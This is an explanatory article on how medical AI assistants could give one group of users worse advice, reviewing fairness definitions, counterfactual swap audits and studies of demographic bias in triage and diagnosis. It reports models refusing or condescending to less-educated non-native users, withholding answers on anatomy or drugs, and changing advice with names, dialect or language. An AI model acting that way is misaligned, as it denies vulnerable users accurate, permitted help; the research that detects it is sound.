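# Worse medical advice for one group of users: how an AI model could discriminate conditionally, and how to detect it

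## What would it mean for a medical assistant to give one group worse advice?

A medical AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write fluent and often accurate replies. Many people now consult one before they see a doctor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within weeks the company was reporting about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Some of these users want to know how soon they need care, a judgement clinicians call triage.

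An assistant can be good at triage overall and still give some people worse advice. Its behaviour is *group-conditioned* if the quality of its answers changes with the group a user belongs to, or appears to belong to, when the question gives no reason for the change. Apparent membership matters because a chatbot can infer a user's group only from cues, such as a stated identity, a name, a dialect, the language of the message or something the user mentioned in an earlier conversation.

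Suppose an assistant decides whether callers need urgent care, and correctly refers 90% of those who do. In one group, G, which makes up 5% of users, it refers only 82%. If 1,000 callers need urgent care and 50 of them belong to G, the assistant refers 41 of those 50, compared with 45 at the rate for everyone else. Nine people in G who need care are then told to stay at home instead of five. A member of G is nearly twice as likely to be missed (18% against 10%), but the group is so small that the average over all users barely changes.

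### What the caller would see

A user who got the worse advice would probably notice nothing odd. The best guide to what a missed emergency looks like on the screen is the set of real answers in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. They gave ChatGPT Health written patient cases and asked it to choose among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home up to "Go to the ER now". One case described a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Low oxygen, weak airflow and a raised carbon dioxide reading pointed to impending respiratory failure, so the right answer was the emergency department. In 28 of 32 runs, including runs without the test results, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within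 24 to 48 hours.

The explanations were calm and sensible. In one, the tool noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, so "it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". A white woman and a Black woman received almost the same sentence, so these answers are no evidence of a group gap, but they show what one could look like. A caller outside G who describes her wheezing could be told to go today, while a caller in G with the same wheezing gets a considerate paragraph that omits the carbon dioxide reading and suggests waiting a few days to see a doctor. The worse answer could also mention the warning sign. Mount Sinai reported that in one asthma scenario the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Each caller sees only her own answer, and the worse one would be reasonable advice for a milder attack.

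### Differences that are not discrimination

Good medical advice often depends on who is asking. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells family doctors to refer a patient aged 30 or over with an unexplained breast lump urgently for suspected cancer, and to consider a non-urgent referral if the patient is younger. A woman who reports persistent bloating, especially at 50 or over, should have tests for ovarian cancer, which a man with the same symptom doesn't need.

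Ancestry can matter too, though it is a cruder guide. *Carbatrol (carbamazepine) Extended-Release Capsules*, an epilepsy drug label from the American regulator, the FDA, warns of severe and sometimes fatal skin reactions. The estimated rate is 1 to 6 per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations and about ten times higher in some Asian countries. Much of the risk is linked to an inherited gene variant, HLA-B\*1502, and the FDA wants patients with ancestry in at-risk populations screened for it before they start the drug. But more than 15% of people in Hong Kong and Thailand test positive for the variant, against fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea, so "Asian" is a poor guide to who carries it. The FDA also warns that ancestry is often mixed and hard to determine.

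So an assistant can fail a group by treating it like everyone else. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to do so unjustly, and that machine-learning research tends to conflate the two. Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as the standard. Their own benchmark mixes questions where groups warrant different answers with questions where they do not, and yields two scores. The first is the share of questions warranting different answers that a model gets right by differentiating. An assistant that never mentioned HLA-B\*1502 to anyone would do badly on this score. The second measures how far the model limits its differentiating to the cases that warrant it, and here the invented assistant would do badly.

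Current models seem to lean towards treating everyone alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* and argue that models often fall back on this easier rule when it is hard to judge whether a group difference matters. Prompting the models to decide whether the difference was relevant before answering gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The questions covered topics like affirmative action and cultural appropriation, so we can only guess how far the habit extends to advice about bloating or epilepsy drugs.

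A gap can also arise because a model knows less about the illnesses a group tends to have. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak performance on language used *by* a group from weak performance on facts *about* it, and attribute both largely to how well the training text represents the group. The second kind can produce the same numbers as the running example. Suppose an assistant catches 92% of common emergencies and 52% of one rarer emergency, whoever the caller is. If the rarer one makes up 5% of emergencies in the general population, the overall rate is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52, or 90%. If it makes up 25% of emergencies in G, the rate there is 82%. People in G get answers as good as anyone else with the same illness would get. The harm to G is just as large, but the remedy is to improve the model's knowledge of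 one disease, and an auditor testing whether the assistant responds differently to names or dialects would find no difference.

Finally, a model may give everyone bad advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), all of them from two scenarios, the asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. Across the cases that clearly called for a doctor within two days or sooner, it under-triaged 19 of 112 responses when the patient was Black and 16 of 112 when the patient was white. That difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't rule out a large effect of race, because the confidence interval ran from half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds.

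The 51.6% figure is shaky. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the reference versions of the same emergency vignettes. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer, and 50% when the models could answer in prose. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, three models scored between 0% and 24% with a forced letter and 100% without one. If the format alone makes every answer right or every answer wrong, the test can't show a difference between groups.

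### Treatment, impact and the swap

American discrimination law has terms for much of this. *Disparate treatment* means that group membership itself changes the decision, as when the assistant sees a name common in G and responds with less urgency. *Disparate impact* means that a rule which ignores the group still harms it more. Wang and colleagues give a simple example in one of their legal questions, where a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. The rule applies to everybody, but it burdens a woman who wears a hijab far more than a man who likes baseball caps. The assistant that is weak on a disease common in G and the one that gives everybody the same carbamazepine advice are both examples of disparate impact.

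Hiding a user's group from the model does not rule out worse advice for that group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) explains why with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race, even if it never records race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can remove the unfairness by including race in the calculation, because it can then estimate how much of the preference for red cars reflects aggression. With a medical assistant, spelling, postcode and choice of words can all stand in for a group that nobody named.

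Their alternative is to ask what would have happened to the same person in another group. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if its probability stays the same:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is any other group, x is everything else known about the person, Ŷ is the decision, and y is any value the decision could take, such as "refer". Both sides describe the same person, who actually belongs to a. To compute the right-hand side, we infer the person's background circumstances from what is known, change the group to a′, and recompute whatever the group would have influenced.

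That last step causes a problem in medicine. Suppose that poverty gives members of G more heart disease. Under the full definition, moving a caller out of G might also remove the heart disease, so an assistant that responded to the disease would count as unfair. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the definition amounts to demanding equal rates of each decision across groups, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal referral rates would be the wrong goal for triage if one group has more emergencies. The useful version for a medical assistant is narrower and requires the advice to stay the same when only the irrelevant group attribute changes and the clinical facts are held fixed.

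This is also the version that researchers can run. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) recorded a model's urgency rating for a fixed vignette, added one phrase about an attribute such as the patient's race, insurance or housing, and recorded the rating again. The model was told to ignore such attributes, and the randomness in its replies was switched off, so a shift in the rating could be attributed to the phrase. If the gap in the running example came entirely from the assistant recognising G, at least 8 of every 100 G callers with an emergency would get a different verdict after such a swap. Real models do change their answers in tests of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one set of audits in which they did so at rates between 9.9% and 43.8% when only the patient's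 gender changed.

Applied to the four situations, the swap gives these results:

| Situation | Hit rate in G against everyone else | Advice when only the group changes |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned behaviour | 82% against 90% | Changes without a medical reason |
| Advice that rightly varies with sex, age or ancestry | May be equal | Changes, and should |
| Weak knowledge of a disease common in G | 82% against 90% | Stays the same |
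| Equally bad for everyone | Equal and low | Stays the same |

Neither column is enough alone. Hit rates don't show whether the assistant is reacting to the group or doesn't know the disease, and a clinician still has to judge whether a change in the answer was warranted. The swap also doesn't measure the quality of the advice, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge of their definition. An assistant that told every caller to stay at home would pass. The wording of a swap also affects what it compares. Ramaswamy and colleagues stated race for Black patients but not for white patients, so they compared a stated race with an unstated one.

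### Where the difference could come from, and where it could sit

The gap in the running example could have arisen in three ways. The model may have learned it from training text in which G rarely appears or is badly described. It may be a side effect of training meant for something else. Weidinger and colleagues note that efforts to stop models producing toxic language can lower their performance for some social groups. Or someone may have deliberately trained the model to treat G differently. The caller could have the same experience in all three cases.

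The word "model" also covers several parts. A company starts with a trained language model and usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good medical conversations. If few of those examples come from people in G, fine-tuning may do little to improve the advice G receives. The company also adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users usually never see. A line in it about avoiding needless hospital visits could affect some users more than others. Many assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations, which may reveal a user's group long after the user mentioned it. Many retrieve documents while answering, and these may be older or less complete in one language than in another.

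A test covers only the parts of an assistant that are active during the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, and they ran the original 60 vignettes on bare models with no system prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the finished product, but they opened a new conversation for every prompt and told the assistant to rely only on the current message. Both studies could have missed an assistant that gave G worse advice because of something in its memory or in a document it had looked up.

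## Do current models already advise patient groups differently?

Many current models do. They often change their medical answers when researchers change only a line about who the patient is and keep the symptoms and test results fixed. The size of the change depends on the question and the model, and studies differ on which groups get worse advice. Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, a kind of short written patient case that researchers also use to test doctors.

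### More care for some, more tests for others

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai ran what was then the largest of these tests and published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They wrote 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient backgrounds each and gave every version to nine models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Each model made about six recommendations per version, on matters such as urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, for a total of more than 1.7 million.

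*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reports that the models sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations much more often, even when the case gave no clinical reason to. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. It is less clear how often the models altered their decisions, since Mount Sinai's account uses the word "occasionally" and UCSF's uses "often". Both could be fair descriptions of the same data, because even a small share of 1.7 million recommendations is a large number.

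Extra care can harm a homeless patient. An invasive procedure can injure someone who didn't need it, and a mental health referral can distract a doctor from a physical cause. Extra referrals can also make a simple score misleading. Suppose an assistant refers 95% of the callers in group G who need urgent care, and 90% of the other callers who need it. It also refers half of the G callers with nothing urgent, but only a fifth of the other callers with nothing urgent. A score that counts only the emergencies caught would show the assistant favouring G, even though callers in G make far more wasted trips to hospital and some of them may learn to ignore its advice.

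Mental health referrals also stood out in a study of bowel complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Each case had a plain version and 33 versions that described the patient's social background. Ten models answered four questions about every version, giving 136,000 answers in total. The questions were whether the illness was functional (a disorder in which the bowel works badly without visible disease), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer them for mental health care.

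The differences were largest and most frequent on the last question. The odds of a mental health recommendation were 1.63 times as high as in the plain version for a homeless Black patient, 1.50 for a Black transgender woman and 1.49 for a patient on a low income. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the chance of a recommendation rises by less than these ratios. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of plain cases, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 27%.

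It is hard to say how many of the extra referrals were mistakes, because Levartovsky and colleagues compared the answers with those for the plain version rather than with good care. Losing a home or a job can damage a person's mental health, and a good doctor might ask about it. The researchers also pooled the ten models without comparing them, so a few strongly affected models could account for much of the result.

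Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in all 32 combinations and ran each version 25 times, which produced 45,600 answers. The models recommended referring uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of the gap came from Qwen. The researchers interpret it as a possible refusal to treat people who might not pay. The three models showed no significant difference by income in how often they recommended scans, whereas Omar's nine models had recommended them more often for rich patients.

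*Robust or Suggestible?* (Liu, Zhang and Bala, 2025) tested two models on 1,000 records of cancer patients from an FDA database of reported drug side effects. The models had to predict whether the side effect in each record would happen, and the right answer was always yes. Acting as a general practitioner, GPT-4o said yes for 76.3% of patients if they were homeless and 51.8% if they owned a home. This made it more accurate for homeless patients, but a simpler reading is that the model expects more to go wrong for poor people. A model that predicted harm for everybody would have scored 100%. In one response, a model explained a lower risk of falling by saying that the patient's college degree implied "better cognitive function". The prompt also told the models that the answer without social information was yes, then asked them to reconsider with that information. That practically invites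 a change of answer, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Textbook cases and unclear ones

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of when a patient's identity matters. The researchers had ten models from five developers name a single diagnosis from vignettes about people who might have anorexia. Half of the 1,152 vignettes described textbook anorexia, and half were deliberately vague. A header gave the patient's gender, race, age group, social class, fluency in English and type of area. Within each matched pair, the clinical text below the header was identical.

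In the textbook cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. An auditor who had used only those cases would have found no disparity. In the vague cases, the rate of anorexia diagnoses fell to 23.6% and depended heavily on the header. The models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of white patients, 15.6% of Black patients and 7.4% of Latine (Latino or Latina) patients. They diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients.

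In the study, Black patients had about six times the odds of a depression diagnosis that white patients had. All ten models showed a gap in the same direction, with odds ratios from 2.7 for a small Llama model to 11.7 for Mistral's large one, so choosing a bigger model was no protection. But the pattern differed between men and women. White women never received a depression diagnosis in 720 attempts across the ten models, so the 24.8% rate for white patients came entirely from men, about half of whom got that diagnosis. In an analysis that separated the sexes, Black men had roughly half the odds of white men. The overall rate of 62% for Black patients therefore implies that the models diagnosed depression in more than 70% of Black women. The gap between white and Black women is so large that the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its exact size.

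It is also unclear which patients the models served poorly. McCalla and colleagues regard the vague cases as mostly consistent with anorexia, but the one they print sounds at least as much like depression. It describes a teenager who lost his appetite after a stressful event, has withdrawn from people and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. If depression is the better diagnosis for such cases, the models served white women worst.

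The Chinese models' diagnoses also shifted with the patient's background, but no group consistently got worse lists. Changing the background moved the experts' preferred diagnosis up or down the models' lists in 11 of the 19 cases. In one emergency case, the experts ranked acid reflux first and a blood clot in the lung third. The models ranked reflux lower and the clot higher for men than for women, so men got the worse list if the problem was reflux but the better one if it was the clot. The largest gap came in a case of panic attack, where the models' top three included the experts' diagnosis 53.3% of the time for a patient with primary schooling and 31.8% for one with a university education. For Qwen alone, the figures were 98.3% and 30.8%.

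### When the description is of the user

The vignettes so far describe a patient to the model, as a doctor might. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own wheezing is both the patient and the user, and a model may also adjust its answer based on who the user seems to be.

The best-known test of this is in Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024). *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. It did not involve triage. The paper compared the answers that GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 model gave with and without a biography.

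On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops could have been chance. Accuracy fell furthest for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country mattered less for educated users, although Claude did significantly worse for those from Iran.

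Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, against 3.61% when there was no biography. Not all models did this; GPT-4 refused the same users 0.03% of the time. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply turned down a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided subjects including anatomy, women's health and drugs. This may be the most worrying result for a medical assistant, because Claude gave other users the correct answer.

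The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures in places, which may have exaggerated the effect. The models they tested are also old now. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) studies the same question for open-ended answers and sensitive topics such as race and religion. More recent evidence of a language penalty comes from prompts that don't state the user's identity. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 downloadable models and found substantial differences in response quality between the least and most fluent English prompts. Their prompts asked for help with writing, so the result may not apply to medical questions.

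A model can also give one group the same facts in a form that is harder to use. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) generated medical questions and had the small version of Llama 3 answer 500 for each of 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups. Intersex patients got longer answers that were harder to read. Their answers averaged −3.5 on a common readability scale, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men (higher scores mean easier text). American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the least readable answers in all five medical categories.

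These gaps matter less than they might, because the answers were almost unreadable for everyone. On a second formula, even the men's replies scored at grade 22.5, about ten years beyond the end of high school. Kondrup and Imouza didn't check whether the advice was correct. The profiles also didn't all receive the same questions, although the model that wrote the questions didn't know which profile each one was for.

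### Newer models, and studies that found little

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2026 in a study of childhood obesity, *Same child, different risk*. They typed 78 prompts into the public websites of seven chatbots, three times each. The models included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3. Most of the prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. Each comparison had six versions, covering topics such as diet, sleep and family history.

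When the prompts gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, DeepSeek and Gemini rated the Black child at higher risk than the white child on all six topics. GLM did so on five, and Claude, Grok and Qwen on four. ChatGPT rated these two children's risk as equal every time, but it rated the low-income child at higher risk on five topics and the Latino child on one. Together, the seven models rated the low-income child at higher risk in 40 of 42 decisions.

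This is only indirect evidence about advice. Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity, so a model that picks them may be repeating a true statistic and ignoring the instruction that everything else is equal. The prompts also compare two groups directly, whereas a worried parent would ask about their own child. A model could recognise the comparison as a question about prejudice, answer "equal", and still respond differently to two parents who each describe one child. ChatGPT was even-handed when comparing groups, but when the prompt described a child without mentioning any group, none of its 18 answers noted that risk varies between groups. Even these models have since been succeeded by newer ones.

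Some older studies found no difference. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024, 22 of which reported some bias. One of the exceptions, by Ito and colleagues, found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial groups. Andreadis and colleagues found none in its diagnoses either, though GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people, which may be sensible.

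The figure of 22 out of 24 makes the problem look more settled than it is. Several of the studies were about things like recommendation letters, legal language or generated images, and a study counted as finding bias even if only some of its comparisons showed it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues also warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Their count of 10 out of 11 studies finding racial bias also seems too high, because they describe two of the studies of race as finding no significant difference, which would leave nine at most.

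*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites two earlier results that help show how much of this matters to patients. On FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 question pairs that differ only in the patient's group, twelve models showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups. The eight-point gap in the running example is well within that range. The second result comes from an audit of emergency triage that used patient outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. It found harmful changes when a case mentioned homelessness, age, substance use, a psychiatric history or frequent visits to the department, but none for race, language or insurance.

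That conflicts with several of the other results, and the results also conflict on education and sex. Less educated users got worse answers in the MIT study, but the Chinese models were better at recognising a panic attack in a less educated patient. Most of the models tested on eating disorders diagnosed anorexia more often in men, but the smaller Llama and Mistral models diagnosed it more often in women. Homelessness was the most consistent factor, changing the answers in Omar's emergency cases, the bowel cases, the drug-safety test and the triage audit.

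Some of the disagreement between studies must come from their choice of models. More of it probably comes from what each study counted, because an extra referral, a missed diagnosis and a pessimistic forecast are different kinds of harm. An auditor who tested a new assistant only for the gaps earlier studies reported could easily check the wrong group, or expect the gap to run in the wrong direction.

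### What changing one line can prove

As in the swaps described earlier, only the patient's stated identity differs between the two versions of a case, so any change in the answer beyond the model's usual randomness must come from that identity. Nobody can observe how the same human patient would have fared as a member of another group, as McCalla and colleagues note, but a model can answer both versions.

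A comparison with a plain version is weaker evidence, because any added detail might change the answer. That probably doesn't explain the bowel study's results, because some descriptions raised the odds of a mental health referral much more clearly than others. Some traits also matter medically. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoided this problem by having clinicians write vignettes whose findings call for the same initial work-up in men and women.

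None of this explains why a model responds to a patient's identity. It might have learned a stereotype from its training text, or learned a true statistic and misapplied it. Both could produce similar-looking answers, but the difference matters for fixing the problem. UCSF reports that changes to the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in Omar's study. That helps a company running an assistant, but it doesn't show what the changes suppressed or why some bias remained.

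These tests also don't measure harm to patients. A doctor may overrule a strange recommendation, but a person using a chatbot alone has no doctor to do so. Effects may also differ in size between a test and a conversation. The models in the eating-disorder study had to reply with one diagnosis and no explanation, and McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the differences look larger. A model allowed a longer answer could have named both anorexia and depression for every patient.

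Real users also rarely introduce themselves the way these prompts do. One of the eating-disorder headers describes the user as an adolescent woman from a low-income background who identifies as Black, lives in an urban area and speaks limited English. A woman who is short of breath would mention only the symptom. But an assistant with memory might already have most of the other details from earlier conversations, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a biography before each question with that kind of memory in mind.

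## How would the model know who is asking?

The assistant receives clues about users' race, income and schooling even when they don't mention them. Every typed message is in a particular language, tells the story in a particular way and often contains traces of a dialect. The model also receives the user's earlier messages in the conversation and, if the assistant has memory, notes from past conversations. It gets the user's first name only if the user signs a message or the account or memory supplies it. Only models that take in sound directly receive accent and pitch, because software that first turns speech into text passes on just the words.

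Each of these clues can act as a *proxy* for a group, like the red cars in the insurance example.

### Memory and earlier conversations

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories of 766 users included a total of 7,051 saved memories. A model classified 41% of the memories as containing health-related disclosures, and 62% of those disclosures as mainly about age, gender or occupation. Users had asked ChatGPT to save fewer than 5% of the memories, and it saved the rest unprompted. These figures are rough, because the same model rated 82% of the memories as posing no privacy risk, which is hard to reconcile with 41% containing health information. OpenAI has also changed how memory works since then.

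*The Personalization Trap* (2025) suggests that such notes affect the answers. It tested how well 15 models understood emotions when their memory contained user profiles. The profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 models, and answers changed more often for disadvantaged users. The questions weren't medical, but the paper proposes the same kind of test for triage.

Earlier conversations can give a model clues about who is asking, even if nobody has stored a fact about the user. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real chats by people who had recorded their ethnicity, gender and age, and added one question to the end of each, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently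 on just under half of the medical questions. Across all the medical questions, Black users were more likely to be advised to seek care.

"Differently" here means a statistically significant shift in the model's probability of answering yes, which could be too small to change the advice often. Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical questions each model was least sure about. The chats differed in subject as well as style, so the model may have reacted to what people talked about.

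The person typing may not be the patient. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries and separated those about the user's own health from those about a dependent. If a mother asks about her son's fever, the writing style and any stored memories the assistant draws on are hers. An assistant that reacted to these cues could give the boy worse advice because of his mother's group.

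### Names and dialect

Researchers often use names to test for bias because they are easy to swap. In a well-known hiring experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names, even though their CVs were identical. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested for a similar bias in medicine. Some of its cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name, such as Todd Walsh or Lakisha Washington. The researchers expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels might hide, because models may have learned to answer carefully when a prompt mentions race.

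The study found no such bias. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The result is firmer for pain ratings than for prescriptions, because the first part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids. The study used at least two names for each group, and ten in its larger set of cases. With only one name per group, a model's unusual response to the name "Todd" could be mistaken for a response to white men in general.

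A user's dialect affects how they word a request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuations models prefer. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six leaned towards standard English overall, and the dialect's grammar triggered this preference more strongly than its other features did.

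A preference for standard grammar needn't affect advice, and the evidence on decisions is mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite one study in which models proposed harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English. They cite another in which the dialect didn't significantly affect which universities or places to live the models recommended.

### Language

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages. The 38-year-old patient had a two-week headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Painkillers hadn't helped. These symptoms could mean a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull, so a model could plausibly recommend either a doctor's appointment or the emergency room. Wong ran each version 30 times as written and 30 times with an added sentence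 telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

| Language of the prompt | Emergency room advice, no location given | Emergency room advice, US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the differences. The model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language. When Wong had the model translate the Japanese prompt into English and then assess the translation, the share of runs that recommended the emergency room rose from 0% to 37%, close to the 30% for the original English prompt.

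Naming a location could also lower the rate, which fell to 7% when the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo and to zero with Mumbai. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits. In Japan patients usually go to a clinic first, while American doctors tend to be more cautious. The model's written reasons never mentioned location.

The guess may be right for a Japanese speaker in Tokyo, but it could be wrong for a Hindi speaker in San Francisco. Wong suggests putting the patient's location in the system prompt or having the assistant ask for it.

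But location can't be the whole explanation, because the six rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when the prompts named the country. If language mattered only because it suggested a country, those rates should have been similar. The model may have assumed that a Chinese speaker in America has no regular doctor, but the study can't show that. It also covers only one model and one case. With 30 runs per version, the Spanish and Chinese rates without a location could differ from the others by chance. Neither clinicians nor independent native speakers checked that the prompts were equivalent, and Wong didn't have doctors judge which advice was right.

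### The way a patient tells the story

Two patients can report the same facts in the same language but in very different tones. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' cases in a more colourful or more anxious tone, then compared the triage decisions of five models with those of ten doctors. The colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points, from 91.7%, and Qwen's by 16. For Qwen and Llama, changing the tone lowered accuracy more than changing the patient's gender.

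A rewrite might make someone sound sicker, which could justify different advice. So the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors made the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over the changes of tone and gender, Qwen's accuracy still fell by 13 points and GPT-4o's by 3.6, while the doctors' barely changed. Selecting these cases partly explains why the doctors look steady, but it doesn't explain why the models changed their answers.

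Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, studied the patient's voice more directly. They took 1,000 cases from questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had a model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice resembles a doctor's notes. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient describes the illness along with worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient often mentions family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. The researchers told the model not to use demographic labels. A separate check confirmed that every original fact was still present, and three physicians who reviewed 300 of the retellings found no fact missing or altered.

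Singh and colleagues gave all 3,000 retellings to 12 downloadable models, two of which had extra medical training. On average, the models got 63.5% of the questions right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Across the two patient voices combined, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower than in the clinical voice, which meant 26% more errors. All 12 models did worse in both patient voices. Larger models were more accurate, but their drop in accuracy was no smaller. None of the 12 was very large, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

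One case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become irritable, muddles his accounts and struggles to find words. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the cultural voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the full explanation, because eight models also chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic voice, where he says "I ain't seeing things". That version also ended with the full text of the original exam case.

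The patient versions differ from the clinical one in other ways too. They are more than twice as long, they often add details such as a home remedy, and about half leave out the patient's age in figures. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain the penalty:

- **Length.** The penalty was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half.
- **Added details.** The penalty did not grow with the amount of extra medical information.
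- **Missing age.** When both patient versions gave the age in figures, the penalty fell slightly, to 8.5 points. On the 106 questions that also had almost no added medical detail, it was 6.5.
- **Missing facts.** The model that wrote the retellings had pasted the whole original case onto the end of 84 socioeconomic versions. The penalty on these was still 6.8 points.
- **Memorised questions.** The penalty was similar on the exam set's training questions (9.7) and its test questions (9.0), which argues against a large effect of memorisation.

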